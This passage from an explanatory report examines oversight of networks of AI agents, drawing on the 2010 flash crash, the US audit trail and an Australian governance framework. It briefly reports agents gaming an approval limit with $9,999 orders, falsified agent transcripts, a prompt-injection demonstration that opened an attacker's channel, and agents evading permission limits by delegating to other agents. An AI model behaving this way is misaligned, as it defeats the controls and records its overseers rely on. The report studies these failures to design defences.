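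Most prices had recovered by 3:00. According to the SEC (2010), the regulators' staff published preliminary findings after 12 days but needed 147 days to complete the full report. They relied partly on interviews because they could tell from trading records that a program had stopped, but not why.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report concludes that a large automated order can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market. Its figures give some support for blaming the mutual fund company. In the first 13 minutes, investors with longer-term aims sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 sold by the company's program, while similar investors bought only about 50,000. Without the program, these buyers could have bought all of the remaining 45,000, assuming they had still bought as much.

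However, the program sold its other 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, mostly while prices were rising, so the effect of its selling depended heavily on what other traders were doing. The company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using a mix of manual and automated trading. Can Turtles Fly's post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a New York Times report that officials had identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which said it sold because it feared Europe's crisis would spread.

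In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". Duffy (2010), speaking for CME, told the Senate that CME's markets had functioned properly. CME had an interest in saying so, but the success of its five-second pause supports at least part of the claim.

The most detailed work on high-frequency traders used the futures market's audit trail. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six types by how they traded. In a 2011 version, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. By 2014, they described this contribution more precisely, saying that high-frequency traders took the available offers ahead of slower traders, who then faced worse prices. In the final version, they found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when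 prices fell.

These findings are compatible. A program can trade exactly as it does on a calm day and still do harm when everyone else is trying to sell, so testing it in calm conditions would not reveal the harm.

In 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. Cancelled orders never become trades, so investigators with only a list of trades could not have found them.

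### Linking orders across firms

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. It adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that before the CAT, regulators had to combine records from many sources. This was slow and prone to error, partly because the records often lacked a common identifier.

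The CAT solves this with what its plan calls a "daisy chain". Both the sender and the receiver of an order report it, and a shared identifier connects their reports. In this simplified, invented example, a customer's order passes through two brokers:

| Reported by | Event | Firm's own identifier | Shared identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives the customer's order | A17 | None |
| Broker A | Sends it to broker B | A17 | R52 |
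| Broker B | Receives it | B08 | R52 |
| Broker B | Sends it to the exchange | B08 | R90 |
| Exchange | Receives and executes it | X33 | R90 |

The operator matches R52 with R52 and R90 with R90, then gives all five events one CAT order identifier. If broker B omitted its reports, the chain would break after A's second event, and the operator would know where to look. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to improvise a similar check, but two-sided reporting makes it routine in the CAT.

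Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade and correct errors by the third day. Regulators get the corrected, linked data by the sixth day, so they can use the CAT to investigate a crash but get the data far too late to stop one.

The chain also covers only orders that firms pass to one another. When one program sells because another has moved the price, no identifier connects the two decisions. Investigators have to infer that influence from the sequence of events, so the firms' clocks must agree. Brokers must keep the clocks they use for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of official American time. Two brokers' clocks could still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone may not show which firm acted first. At the height of the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged about 190 contracts in 100 milliseconds.

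Even a complete CAT would not be enough to reconstruct the whole flash crash. The CAT covers shares and listed options but not futures, where the crash began. Futures have a different regulator and separate records.

### Cost, privacy and control

In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was $248 million. One reason for the increase is that firms reported 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year expected in the plan. At that volume, the final 2025 budget of $188 million comes to about $1.20 per million events, not counting what firms spend to prepare their reports. The budget for 2026 is $156 million.

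Some of the cost cuts limit what investigators can do. In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete CAT data older than three years. If the CAT had covered futures in 2010 under this rule, the exchanges could have deleted its records of Sarao's orders before anyone charged him.

The original plan also required customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that collecting this information violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages between 2020 and January 2026. The CAT now gives each customer an anonymous identifier that regulators can use to follow one person's trades across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers separately for the customer's name.

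This reduces the damage from a leak of the CAT, but the older system that regulators usually use to request names is still a weak point. One commenter told the SEC that a single reply could contain many thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for brokers, wants a more secure system to replace the older one. An anonymous identifier also does not fully address the worry about surveillance, since a regulator can still find out whose identifier it is. The SEC has asked for comments on how to stop staff from targeting someone out of personal or political hostility.

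Joint ownership by rivals has led to disputes over votes and costs. Each exchange has a vote, and FINRA, whose subsidiary runs the database, complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. A court struck down one method of sharing the costs in July 2025. Under the interim replacement, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Opponents have also challenged the interim method in court.

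On 20 November, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take direct control of the CAT, using money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same information. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC recovers its funding through fees on exchanges, so investors would probably still bear much of the cost. The existing rules remain in force while the SEC considers comments. In August, the SEC's chairman said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

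The exchanges dislike the cost but do not want to lose the database. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that they told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback".

### Stopping the market without finding a culprit

A trading halt stops everyone at once. During the flash crash, pausing helped the futures market, where CME stopped all E-Mini trading together and buyers had time to return while nobody could sell. It hurt the stock market, where firms stopped their programs separately and sellers who kept trading found fewer and fewer buyers.

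After the crash, the SEC introduced pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with moving price limits. For most large companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. When the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. These limits prevent a sale at one cent, whichever program sends the order.

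In 2010, a market-wide trading halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the flash crash did not reach that threshold. Regulators have since changed the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index reached the 7% threshold on four days. It closed more than 7% down on three of them, so a halt doesn't prevent further losses. Halts are meant to give people time to check their information and find buyers. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That is encouraging, but the exchanges were judging their own safeguard, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without it.

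The prospect of a halt may also make investors trade earlier. If the index is down 6%, an investor who planned to sell in the afternoon may sell immediately, before a halt makes it impossible. Enough such sales could trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. March 2020 is a poor test of it because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for the threshold to change how people traded.

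### What networks of LLM agents lack

The SEC can impose duties on exchanges, and exchanges can impose them on their members. The CAT still took 14 years to complete. No regulator has comparable power over every owner whose agents may interact, and the owners may be in different countries.

Brokers also have to register, so every reported order has a known firm behind it. An AI agent may have no lasting identity, and its owner can start a thousand copies in an afternoon. In July, OpenAI's agents formed a network that no register would have listed. Australia's framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries addresses identity and shared logging.

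The content of messages between LLM agents is also harder to standardise than that of orders, because a message can contain almost anything. An order has a price, a quantity and a small number of possible events, such as routing, cancellation or execution. Even so, the CAT accepts several data formats, and SEC staff find that converting them makes the data harder to interpret. A common format for agent messages could show who sent a message and when, but not whether a mailing list it mentioned existed.

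Trading halts require a shared marketplace and a numerical trigger. Agents that communicate through email, shared files and websites have neither. Their actions may also be harder to reverse than the trades that exchanges cancelled in 2010.

An online marketplace for agents could come closest to these conditions. Its operator could register every agent, require offers in a fixed form and suspend all purchases at once, but would have no power over what the same agents did on other sites.

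## Australia's framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries

An organisation that sends a purchasing agent into a marketplace needs to know what it can still inspect, test and stop there. Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote two reports for the Australian government that help organisations work this out. The 2025 report covers teams of agents with one owner, and the 2026 report adds agents that deal with other organisations' agents. Both rely on analysis, invented examples and other people's experiments, so some of the controls they propose have been tested much more than others.

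### Six ways for an agent team to fail

In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six kinds of failure, with an example of each:

- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistake passes down the chain. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents order materials, schedule overtime and book lorries to match.
- In a communication failure, two agents understand the same words differently. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that writes public announcements tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation.
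- Monoculture collapse is an extreme case of correlated errors. Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss a new scheme.
- Conformity bias can mislead a panel of agents planning a product launch. They follow the first agent to argue for social media and ignore better channels.
- An agent with a deficient "theory of mind" doesn't allow for what other agents know or will do. One agent orders games consoles for a 300% rise in demand while another raises their price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell.
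- Mixed motives can set agents with the same owner against each other. A finance agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so a stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

Monoculture and conformity can produce the same unanimous wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Testers can tell them apart by asking each agent for its answer before it sees the others'. If the agents are already wrong in the same way, using different models may help. If they go wrong only after communicating, the owner can hide each agent's answer from the others until all have voted.

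The $9,999 orders show how a rule can fail even when every agent follows it. Each order passes a check on single purchases, and only a check on the week's total would reveal the problem.

Reid and colleagues wrote less about deception because they judged that most risks to organisations in 2025 came from agents' limited abilities. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident a year later are a reason to give deception more weight, although a hacking test is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work.

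### Testing in four stages

No single test predicts how a team of agents will behave in use, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each exposing the organisation to slightly more risk.

1. In simulation, the real agents work in a simplified virtual environment. Testers can add agents, cut off communication or include a faulty agent, which gives early evidence of how the agents affect one another over many rounds.
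2. In a sandbox, the agents face realistic conditions but remain isolated from the outside world. Testers can measure how far an error spreads and what it would cost.
3. In a pilot, the team does real work on a small scale under close supervision. This gives the first evidence of real results.
4. After full release, the owner monitors the team for known failures and gives people a way to report new ones.

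If two stages give different results, the testers should find out why before moving on. For the misread chart, Reid and colleagues suggest planting the figure of 105,000 in a sandbox and adding up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. Testers then show the resulting plans to a human manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the chart. This second measurement is especially useful because it tests the records and supervision as well as the agents.

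Pilots can hide problems because supervisors may correct the agents' mistakes. Suppose staff fix 30 of 500 orders during a pilot and every customer gets the right goods. The agents still got at least 6% of the orders wrong. An owner should therefore count the corrections, and reduce supervision gradually to see whether the agents manage without it.

To allow for the difference between simulation and real use, Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor:

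estimated failure rate in use = *p* × *n*,

where *p* is the failure rate in simulation and *n* is larger when the simulation is less realistic. With *p* = 2% and *n* = 5, the estimate is 10%. They do not say how to calculate *n*, and the formula works only for low failure rates, since 30% multiplied by 4 gives an impossible 120%. It also gives zero if the simulation produced no failures. In that case, testers could use the highest rate consistent with the results. For example, 149 runs without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 2%, which the same safety factor would raise to 10%.

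The results apply only to the team tested. A new model version, an extra tool or a reworded instruction can change how the whole team behaves, so Reid and colleagues advise retesting after such changes. They also recommend comparing the team with a single agent doing the same work. A 5% failure rate for the team would be harder to accept if a single agent failed only 3% of the time.

Developers with a deadline have little reason to look hard for faults, so the testers who try to break the system should work independently of them or be rewarded for finding problems.

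### One purchase under three kinds of governance

An organisation that owns every agent can use all four stages. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide networks into three tiers according to the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they may agree among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. The network owner proposed for the flood response would be such a mediator. An open environment has no common authority.

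Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs servers. It could ask another of the company's agents, which manages spare equipment. It could deal with a supplier's agent in a marketplace that has rules for agents, or with a seller's agent that it finds on the open internet. The table applies the three tiers to this purchase.

| | Company's own stock | Marketplace with shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
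| Who can see the logs? | The company sees all of them | Each firm sees its own; the operator sees its platform's records and whatever else the rules require firms to share | Each side sees its own |
| Who can run a joint test? | The company | The operator, if both firms take part | Nobody, unless the seller agrees |
| Who can stop an agent? | The company can stop either one | Each firm can stop its own; the operator can suspend either from the marketplace | Each side can stop only its own |

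Reid and colleagues use a similar purchase to show what can go wrong. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in a marketplace, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agents are still negotiating. The company's agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

Checking the limit again just before the purchase would prevent this mistake in all three tiers. The tiers differ in what the company can do afterwards. It can cancel a transfer from its own stock. In the marketplace, it must use the dispute process unless the rules provide a cooling-off period. On the open internet, it depends on the seller's cooperation or the courts, so its best protection is a spending cap that the agent cannot exceed.

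An organisation that enters an open environment has two main options. It can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, such as collecting prices for a person to review. Or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this "polycentric governance" and acknowledge that most of the infrastructure it needs is still immature.

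Some of their own examples suggest that an organisation can enter a tier without choosing to, although they write that it enters by choosing to operate there. A company may build a service for human customers and find that the customers are sending agents instead. An outsider can also draw an agent out of the environment its owner intended. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, hidden instructions led an agent to set up a new chat connection, through which an attacker could send it messages. A company could therefore be in an open environment without knowing it, so it needs to check its agents' connections regularly.

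### Three gaps between organisations

Reid and colleagues find three gaps that arise when agents have different owners and that no participant can close alone. One is a broken attribution chain, where each organisation has a log but nobody can join them. The purchasing company's log might show an agreement for delivery on Friday, while the supplier's log shows that the servers left the warehouse on Friday. Without a shared transaction reference, an investigator may not even be able to confirm that the two entries belong together.

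The proposed solution has three parts: a shared system of identities, a common log that reveals any later alteration, and a cryptographic signature from each organisation on its own entries. A signature proves that an organisation vouches for its entries, but not that they are true or that none are missing. To reveal omissions, a log for agents would need both sides to report each interaction, as in the American stock markets' audit trail.

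Complete logs would still leave some failures unexplained. Language models did badly in the attribution experiments even with the whole log, so Reid and colleagues seem too optimistic in thinking that better record-keeping can solve the difficulty of identifying the decisive step.

Another gap is in monitoring, because a company can watch its own agents closely and still miss a pattern across hundreds of companies. Suppose 300 companies' purchasing agents follow the same server prices. One supplier cuts its price slightly, all 300 agents switch to it, and the sudden demand leads it to raise the price again. The agents then move to the next supplier. Suppliers see demand appear and vanish, but each company sees only its own purchase, which looks sensible. Reid and colleagues describe a similar cycle among consumers' agents buying insurance or energy.

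A marketplace operator could detect the cycle by combining data from all participants. It could slow the cycle by requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the purchase, or pause trading automatically. Reid and colleagues want operators to keep the triggers for limits on the use of shared resources secret so that agents cannot plan around them. Stock exchanges publish the triggers for their trading halts, so investors may rush to sell before a halt. But if the triggers are secret, participants cannot check whether the operator applied them fairly.

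Participation in monitoring probably has to be compulsory, at least for price collusion, because the owners of colluding agents profit from the collusion. A marketplace operator that earns a percentage of each sale may also have little incentive to bring high prices down.

The remaining gap is joint evaluation. The purchasing company cannot copy the supplier's agent into its own sandbox, so Reid and colleagues propose a shared test environment that every participant has to use. Without one, a company can build plausible stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, but these are a poor way to find misunderstandings. Two copies of the purchasing agent will probably agree on whether "delivery" means dispatch or arrival, but the supplier's agent may interpret it differently.

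Even a good joint test goes out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens of agents whose strategies have changed. They suggest updating the test environment regularly and measuring whether the agent's own behaviour has drifted since release.

### Giving every agent an accountable owner

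Joining logs or suspending an agent requires knowing which agent acted and who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues recommend a lasting identity for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named owner. The agent should have its own permissions and not use an employee's password. Otherwise the log may show only that someone used a shared account.

An agent may get around limits on its permissions by giving work to another agent. For example, a research agent that is not allowed to buy anything may ask a purchasing agent to buy for it, and language models tend to treat such requests as authorised. The purchasing agent should check who authorised each purchase. An agent that starts helper agents should give them only the permissions they need, and stopping it should stop the helpers too.

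Existing identity standards can do most of this within one organisation. When agents work across organisations, someone has to issue identities that everyone accepts, and no such issuer exists for agents in general. Reid and colleagues compare this with secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates automatically. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to bring the parties together, but none has done so.

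Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because without a central authority there is no reliable way to tell everyone that an agent's credential is no longer valid. Current systems reduce the problem by making credentials expire quickly. A credential that lasts a day could remain usable for almost a day after its owner withdraws it. One that lasts five minutes is safer, but an agent that runs continuously would have to renew it 288 times a day.

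Accountable identities would make it harder for one agent to pose as many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. If 50 of one person's agents praised the same seller, a system that knew their owner could count them as one opinion. This would not help if an attacker took control of agents belonging to 50 different people, because each agent would still have a valid identity. Knowing who is responsible for an agent also doesn't show whether the agent works well.

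### Testing human overseers with planted errors

Many controls end with a person who approves or rejects what an agent proposes. That person may approve almost everything when requests arrive quickly and most are fine. Reid and colleagues suggest testing this by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Organisations can also have experts take plenty of time to decide the correct answers for real past cases, then compare those answers with what reviewers decide at normal working speed.

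Suppose a company plants 40 bad orders while reviewers handle 20 requests an hour, and another 40 while they handle 60 an hour. The reviewers catch 36 of the first group (90%) and 22 of the second (55%). With samples of this size, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 76% to 97% at the slower pace and from 38% to 71% at the faster one. The ranges do not overlap, so the company has good evidence that the faster pace is a problem, though it can't tell exactly how large the effect is.

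The company needs to make sure the system can never carry out a planted order, even if a reviewer approves it. It should also keep planted errors rare, since reviewers who expect many mistakes may look more carefully than usual.

If reviewers miss too much, Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each person handles. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse may not need human review. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or undo its actions, because rejecting a request cannot reverse what the agent has already done.

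In another test, reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished job, why it happened, and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation measures how accurate they are and how long they take. This might show that the logs are too confusing to use even when they are complete.

### Which controls organisations have tried

The examples in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues show large differences in how far the controls have got.

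| Control | In use or tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Standards for use within an organisation; Mastercard's Agent Pay lets shops and banks see that an agent made a purchase | A widely trusted issuer for any owner's agents |
| Logging | AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires records of what agents do | Signed logs that investigators can join across organisations |
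| Monitoring across owners | 13 banks in a 2025 trial by Swift, the payments network, shared fraud patterns but not customer data | Monitoring many owners' LLM agents together |
| Joint testing | Researchers are developing environments where agents compete and cooperate | Compulsory tests with every participant's agents |
| Stopping agents | Trading halts in stock markets; the AI Village's removal of o3 | Halts that work across several platforms |
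| Tests of overseers | No trial with AI agents cited | Planted errors and reconstruction exercises |

The bank trial is the most encouraging precedent for monitoring, because competitors cooperated without handing over their most sensitive data. But those banks all wanted to catch the same criminals, whereas companies whose agents benefit from high prices have no such common interest. In Mastercard's system, which launched in Australia in January 2026, several organisations can recognise an agent's purchase, but only within one payment network whose members already accept its rules.

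By contrast, an organisation could run a test of overseers this month, because it would need no new technology and no agreement with anyone else. The lack of a cited trial is therefore surprising.

### Binding rules and official guidance

The EU AI Act is binding, and Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

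The logging duty covers single systems and does not require two companies to use common identifiers or join their logs. It applies only to logs "under their control", so the attribution chain breaks where one company's control ends. Article 72 of the Act goes a little further by requiring developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse their interaction with other AI systems. A developer could do this using only data from its own side. The company's purchasing agent would probably fall outside both duties anyway, because buying servers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

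Reid and colleagues list Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, as guidance for single agents, but they also cite it for two controls that concern links: tagging data with its origin, so that investigators can follow it from agent to agent, and mapping the data that passes between organisations. The framework therefore covers parts of the network, but it is voluntary, and a company that follows it cannot make its suppliers do the same.

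*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). It is also guidance, not law. The Australian government's summary of the work by Reid and colleagues refers readers to it for making individual agents safe and reliable, and to the three-tier framework for interactions between agents. In practice, an Australian company would need both documents.

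The three-tier framework covers the network most directly, but it is not binding. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the report does not commit the Australian government to any action. They identify problems that voluntary agreements may be unable to solve. For instance, if a harmful instruction spread through several marketplaces, the operators would have to stop their agents together. No organisation has brought the operators together to plan for this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if stopping its agents interrupted other companies' business.

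## Choosing methods for a humanitarian deployment

Like a company that sends a purchasing agent into a marketplace, an aid organisation can usually inspect its own AI system but not its partners'. But it has less time, and a mistake may leave a family without food. The methods worth using depend on which systems aid organisations run and how they check them now.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

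Many organisations now release aid before a flood or drought peaks, when a forecast or measurement crosses an agreed threshold. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 such releases in 54 countries, worth almost $120 million. Not all of them use AI. *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise* (Larsen, 2026) describes a $5 million release in January that depended on water levels measured in the Niger River.

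GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, combines Google's AI flood forecasts with local knowledge to pay households in Nigeria and Bangladesh before a flood, according to NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly*. Google trains one model on river data from much of the world and applies it where local measurements are missing, as the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action* explains. The forecasts cover 80 countries and extend up to seven days ahead.

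The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, uses AI for several jobs. Its HungerMap Live platform combines partners' data with predictive models for more than 50 countries, according to DevelopmentAid's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026). The platform has helped staff decide where to send aid in Somalia. After disasters, WFP uses a tool called DEEP to find damaged buildings in drone images. It also compares photographs of registered people to find anyone who has registered twice.

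WFP's performance claims for such tools need careful reading. Genetic Literacy Project's *Can AI play a signficant role in addressing world hunger?* (2025) repeats WFP's claim that SKAI, another damage-mapping tool, works 13 times faster than manual methods and costs 77% less. Neither figure shows how many damaged buildings the tool misses. The article also reports 99.99% accuracy for the duplicate check. That could mean one error per 10,000 people, or about ten errors in a register of 100,000. But it could also mean one error per 10,000 comparisons, which would produce about 500,000 errors in the same register because 100,000 people form about five billion pairs.

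LLM agents have entered humanitarian work mainly through individual staff. In a survey of 1,729 people in January 2026, 30% said they used AI agents, but only 9% said AI was widely integrated in their organisation, and 23% said their organisation had a formal AI policy (Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026)). Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures probably overstate use across the sector. Fewer than 10% used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite images. Most use involved commercial tools such as ChatGPT, for tasks like writing and translation. Affected people can also use chat services such as Signpost AI, but a survey of staff cannot measure how many people rely on them.

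GiveDirectly's programme clearly links organisations, because one company's AI forecast helps start another organisation's payments. Chains of several AI models, like the one in the flood scenario, are harder to document. WFP has AI tools for predicting hunger, mapping damage and finding duplicates, but describes them as separate. Longer chains may well exist without being reported, since organisations have little reason to publish how their internal systems connect.

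Several organisations can depend on one forecast even without a chain. In Guatemala, four international agencies share a drought trigger and choose recipients jointly, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action* (2026). The trigger had been reached by early June 2026, and the plan provided $4 million for 60,000 people (OCHA, 2026). If such a forecast failed to predict a drought, all four agencies would miss it.

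### How organisations assess these systems

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary framework funded by the British government, provides the most detailed guidance for the sector. They ask organisations to assess each use of AI according to its risk. The assessment typically takes one or two days for internal, advisory uses, and one or two weeks if AI influences whom an organisation helps but people keep oversight. Systems that directly affect access to aid need continuing assessment and the involvement of affected people.

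Organisations record the results on a "Transparency Card", which also names a person with authority to pause the system. If the system is an agent, organisations should confirm that it has defined limits, a reviewable log of its actions, a tested way to stop it, and someone accountable for each automated step. They should then review its outputs and its log every month. McElhinney and colleagues also want contracts to include a right to audit the system, and they advise against buying from a supplier that refuses.

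These requirements are sensible, but organisations still assess themselves. CDAC Network, which maintains the framework, released version 1.2 in August 2026 and describes independent assurance as the next step. In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue that even the most capable agency cannot independently verify its own claims.

The assessment also covers only one use of AI at a time. McElhinney and colleagues recognise that AI can exclude people across several agencies at once, and they require a new assessment when a data source or supplier changes. But they don't require anyone to compare cards from different organisations. Since each card lists data sources, suppliers and model versions, comparing them would be an easy way to start mapping the connections between systems. A technology company outside the humanitarian sector might have no card at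 all, and might regard its forecast as advisory even if an aid organisation uses it to trigger payments.

### Asking affected people about one tool

Nesta, a British research foundation, has tried to include affected people in an independent assessment. *How to manage AI risks* describes its proposed "AI Safety Label", which has three parts: a technical review of the tool, a review of the organisation's ability to use it, and community feedback. The researchers tested the community part in November 2024 in Antakya, a Turkish city devastated by earthquakes in 2023. The tool was the Red Cross's Automated Damage Assessment, which looks for damaged buildings in satellite images.

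Two workshops brought together 24 residents. They watched short animations about how the tool works and where it fails, questioned experts, discussed the risks and voted. Ninety-two percent favoured using the tool in future emergencies. Participants' top priorities for safety measures were staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's effects.

If all 24 people voted, 92% means 22 of them. Even a random sample of that size would only show that support across the city was between about 73% and 99%. This sample was not random, and Nesta chose the material people saw. The reasons people gave may be more useful than the percentage. Some said that local responders had also suffered in the earthquake, which could make human assessments less accurate. They were comparing the tool with the help they would otherwise get, which is a better standard than perfection.

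The workshops could not establish whether the tool was accurate. The accuracy information on the prototype label came from an evaluation by the Red Cross, which developed the tool. Participants also considered the risk that underestimating damage would lead to an unfair distribution of aid. Assessing that risk would require studying how the map is used in later steps, because damage mapping is only one step in deciding who gets aid. Nesta's trial, like SAFE AI, examined a single tool.

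The humanitarians Nesta spoke to liked the idea but did not expect their organisations to adopt the label without strong support from donors or a trial led by large organisations.

### A cash programme that depends on four systems

The following example is constructed, and all its figures are assumptions. A river will flood in six days. In the area that will be under water live 10,000 poor households, each of which should receive $60 beforehand to move food and animals to safety. Four bodies each run one AI system:

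| Body and system | What it passes on | Minimum record | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company: flood forecast | Map of the area expected to flood | Time of issue, model version, map | Its forecast |
| UN office: population estimate | List of settlements in that area | Forecast used, date of population data, list | Its list |
| Charity: eligibility model | Approved households | Settlement list used, model version, decision and reason | Its model, or the whole programme |
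| Mobile-money company: identity check | Payment or refusal | Approval used, software version, time, result, payment | Its check and its payments |

Each body records which version of the previous body's output it used, so an investigator can follow a household's case back to the forecast. The mapping procedure from the flood response would supply most of the table. In this example, it would also show that the population estimate and the eligibility model rely on the same old census, so both may miss families who moved later. The charity should also ask its staff how they merge and clean lists, because if someone uses a commercial chat assistant for this, the programme has a fifth AI system that no one has assessed.

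### Counting the households left out

An error at any of the four stages can keep a household from receiving its payment. The forecast may leave out its village, the population estimate may show the village as empty, the eligibility model may score the family as too well off, or the identity check may fail to match a recipient's face with an old photograph.

| Stage | Eligible households at the start | Wrongly excluded | Share | Households left |
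|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecast | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 9,500 |
| Population estimate | 9,500 | 570 | 6% | 8,930 |
| Eligibility model | 8,930 | 893 | 10% | 8,037 |
| Identity check | 8,037 | 241 | 3% | 7,796 |
| Whole chain | 10,000 | 2,204 | 22% | 7,796 |

No system excludes more than one household in ten, yet the programme excludes more than one in five.

As in the earlier ten-step chain, the total depends on how much the failures overlap. If each body had tested its system on all 10,000 households and found the same percentages, the chain could exclude between 1,000 and 2,400 of them.

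Some overlap is likely, because a recently arrived family may be missing from the census and also have poor documents. Overlap reduces the total but makes it harder to reduce further. If the eligibility model would reject every household with a bad photograph anyway, a perfect identity check would help none of them.

A stage can also be accurate on average and still leave people out. *River Flood Impact Forecasting to Support Humanitarian Anticipatory Action* (Kobler, McCaughey and colleagues, 2026) compared modelled numbers of flood-affected people with reported ones and found overestimates and underestimates but no consistent bias. If a cash programme overcounted one valley by 300 households and undercounted the next by 300, the average error would be zero, but 300 households in the second valley would still be missing from the list.

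After the flood, the charity could measure exclusion in practice by visiting a random sample of households in the affected area. It must not draw the sample from its own register, which omits the people lost in the first two stages. If 88 of 400 eligible households had received nothing, the estimated exclusion rate would be 22%, with a range of about 18% to 26%. Staff could then look up each unpaid household in the four records to find the first stage that excluded it. Only about ten of the 88 would have reached the identity check, too few to judge that stage precisely.

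### Three faults for a rehearsal

The four bodies could rehearse with a past flood, invented households and no real money. Three faults would test different weaknesses:

1. The organisers send the UN office an old forecast with a new date. This tests whether anyone compares the forecast with river levels or the previous map.
2. They remove a settlement of 300 households from the population list. The list still arrives on time and in the right format, and the experiments with agent teams showed how easily missing content goes unnoticed.
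3. They disconnect the identity service. This tests whether the payment software records "no answer" as "no match" and refuses people because of a poor connection.

For each fault, the organisers should record who noticed it, how long this took, and how many households had lost their payment by then. They should also check whether the person with authority to intervene could be reached and knew what to do. If the technology company declines to take part, the others can use one of its saved forecasts.

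Like a simulation, one rehearsal gives better evidence of weakness than of safety. Staff who notice one missing settlement might still miss the next.

### Monitoring payments and deciding what to halt

During payment, the charity should watch the share of households refused in each settlement. Suppose the identity check normally refuses 3% of eligible households, or six in a settlement of 200. An alarm at 15 refusals would go off by chance in about 0.1% of settlements. Across 40 settlements, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 5%. If a fault raised the refusal rate to 15%, the alarm would almost certainly go off. Field staff can count refusals on paper and apply the same limit without an internet connection.

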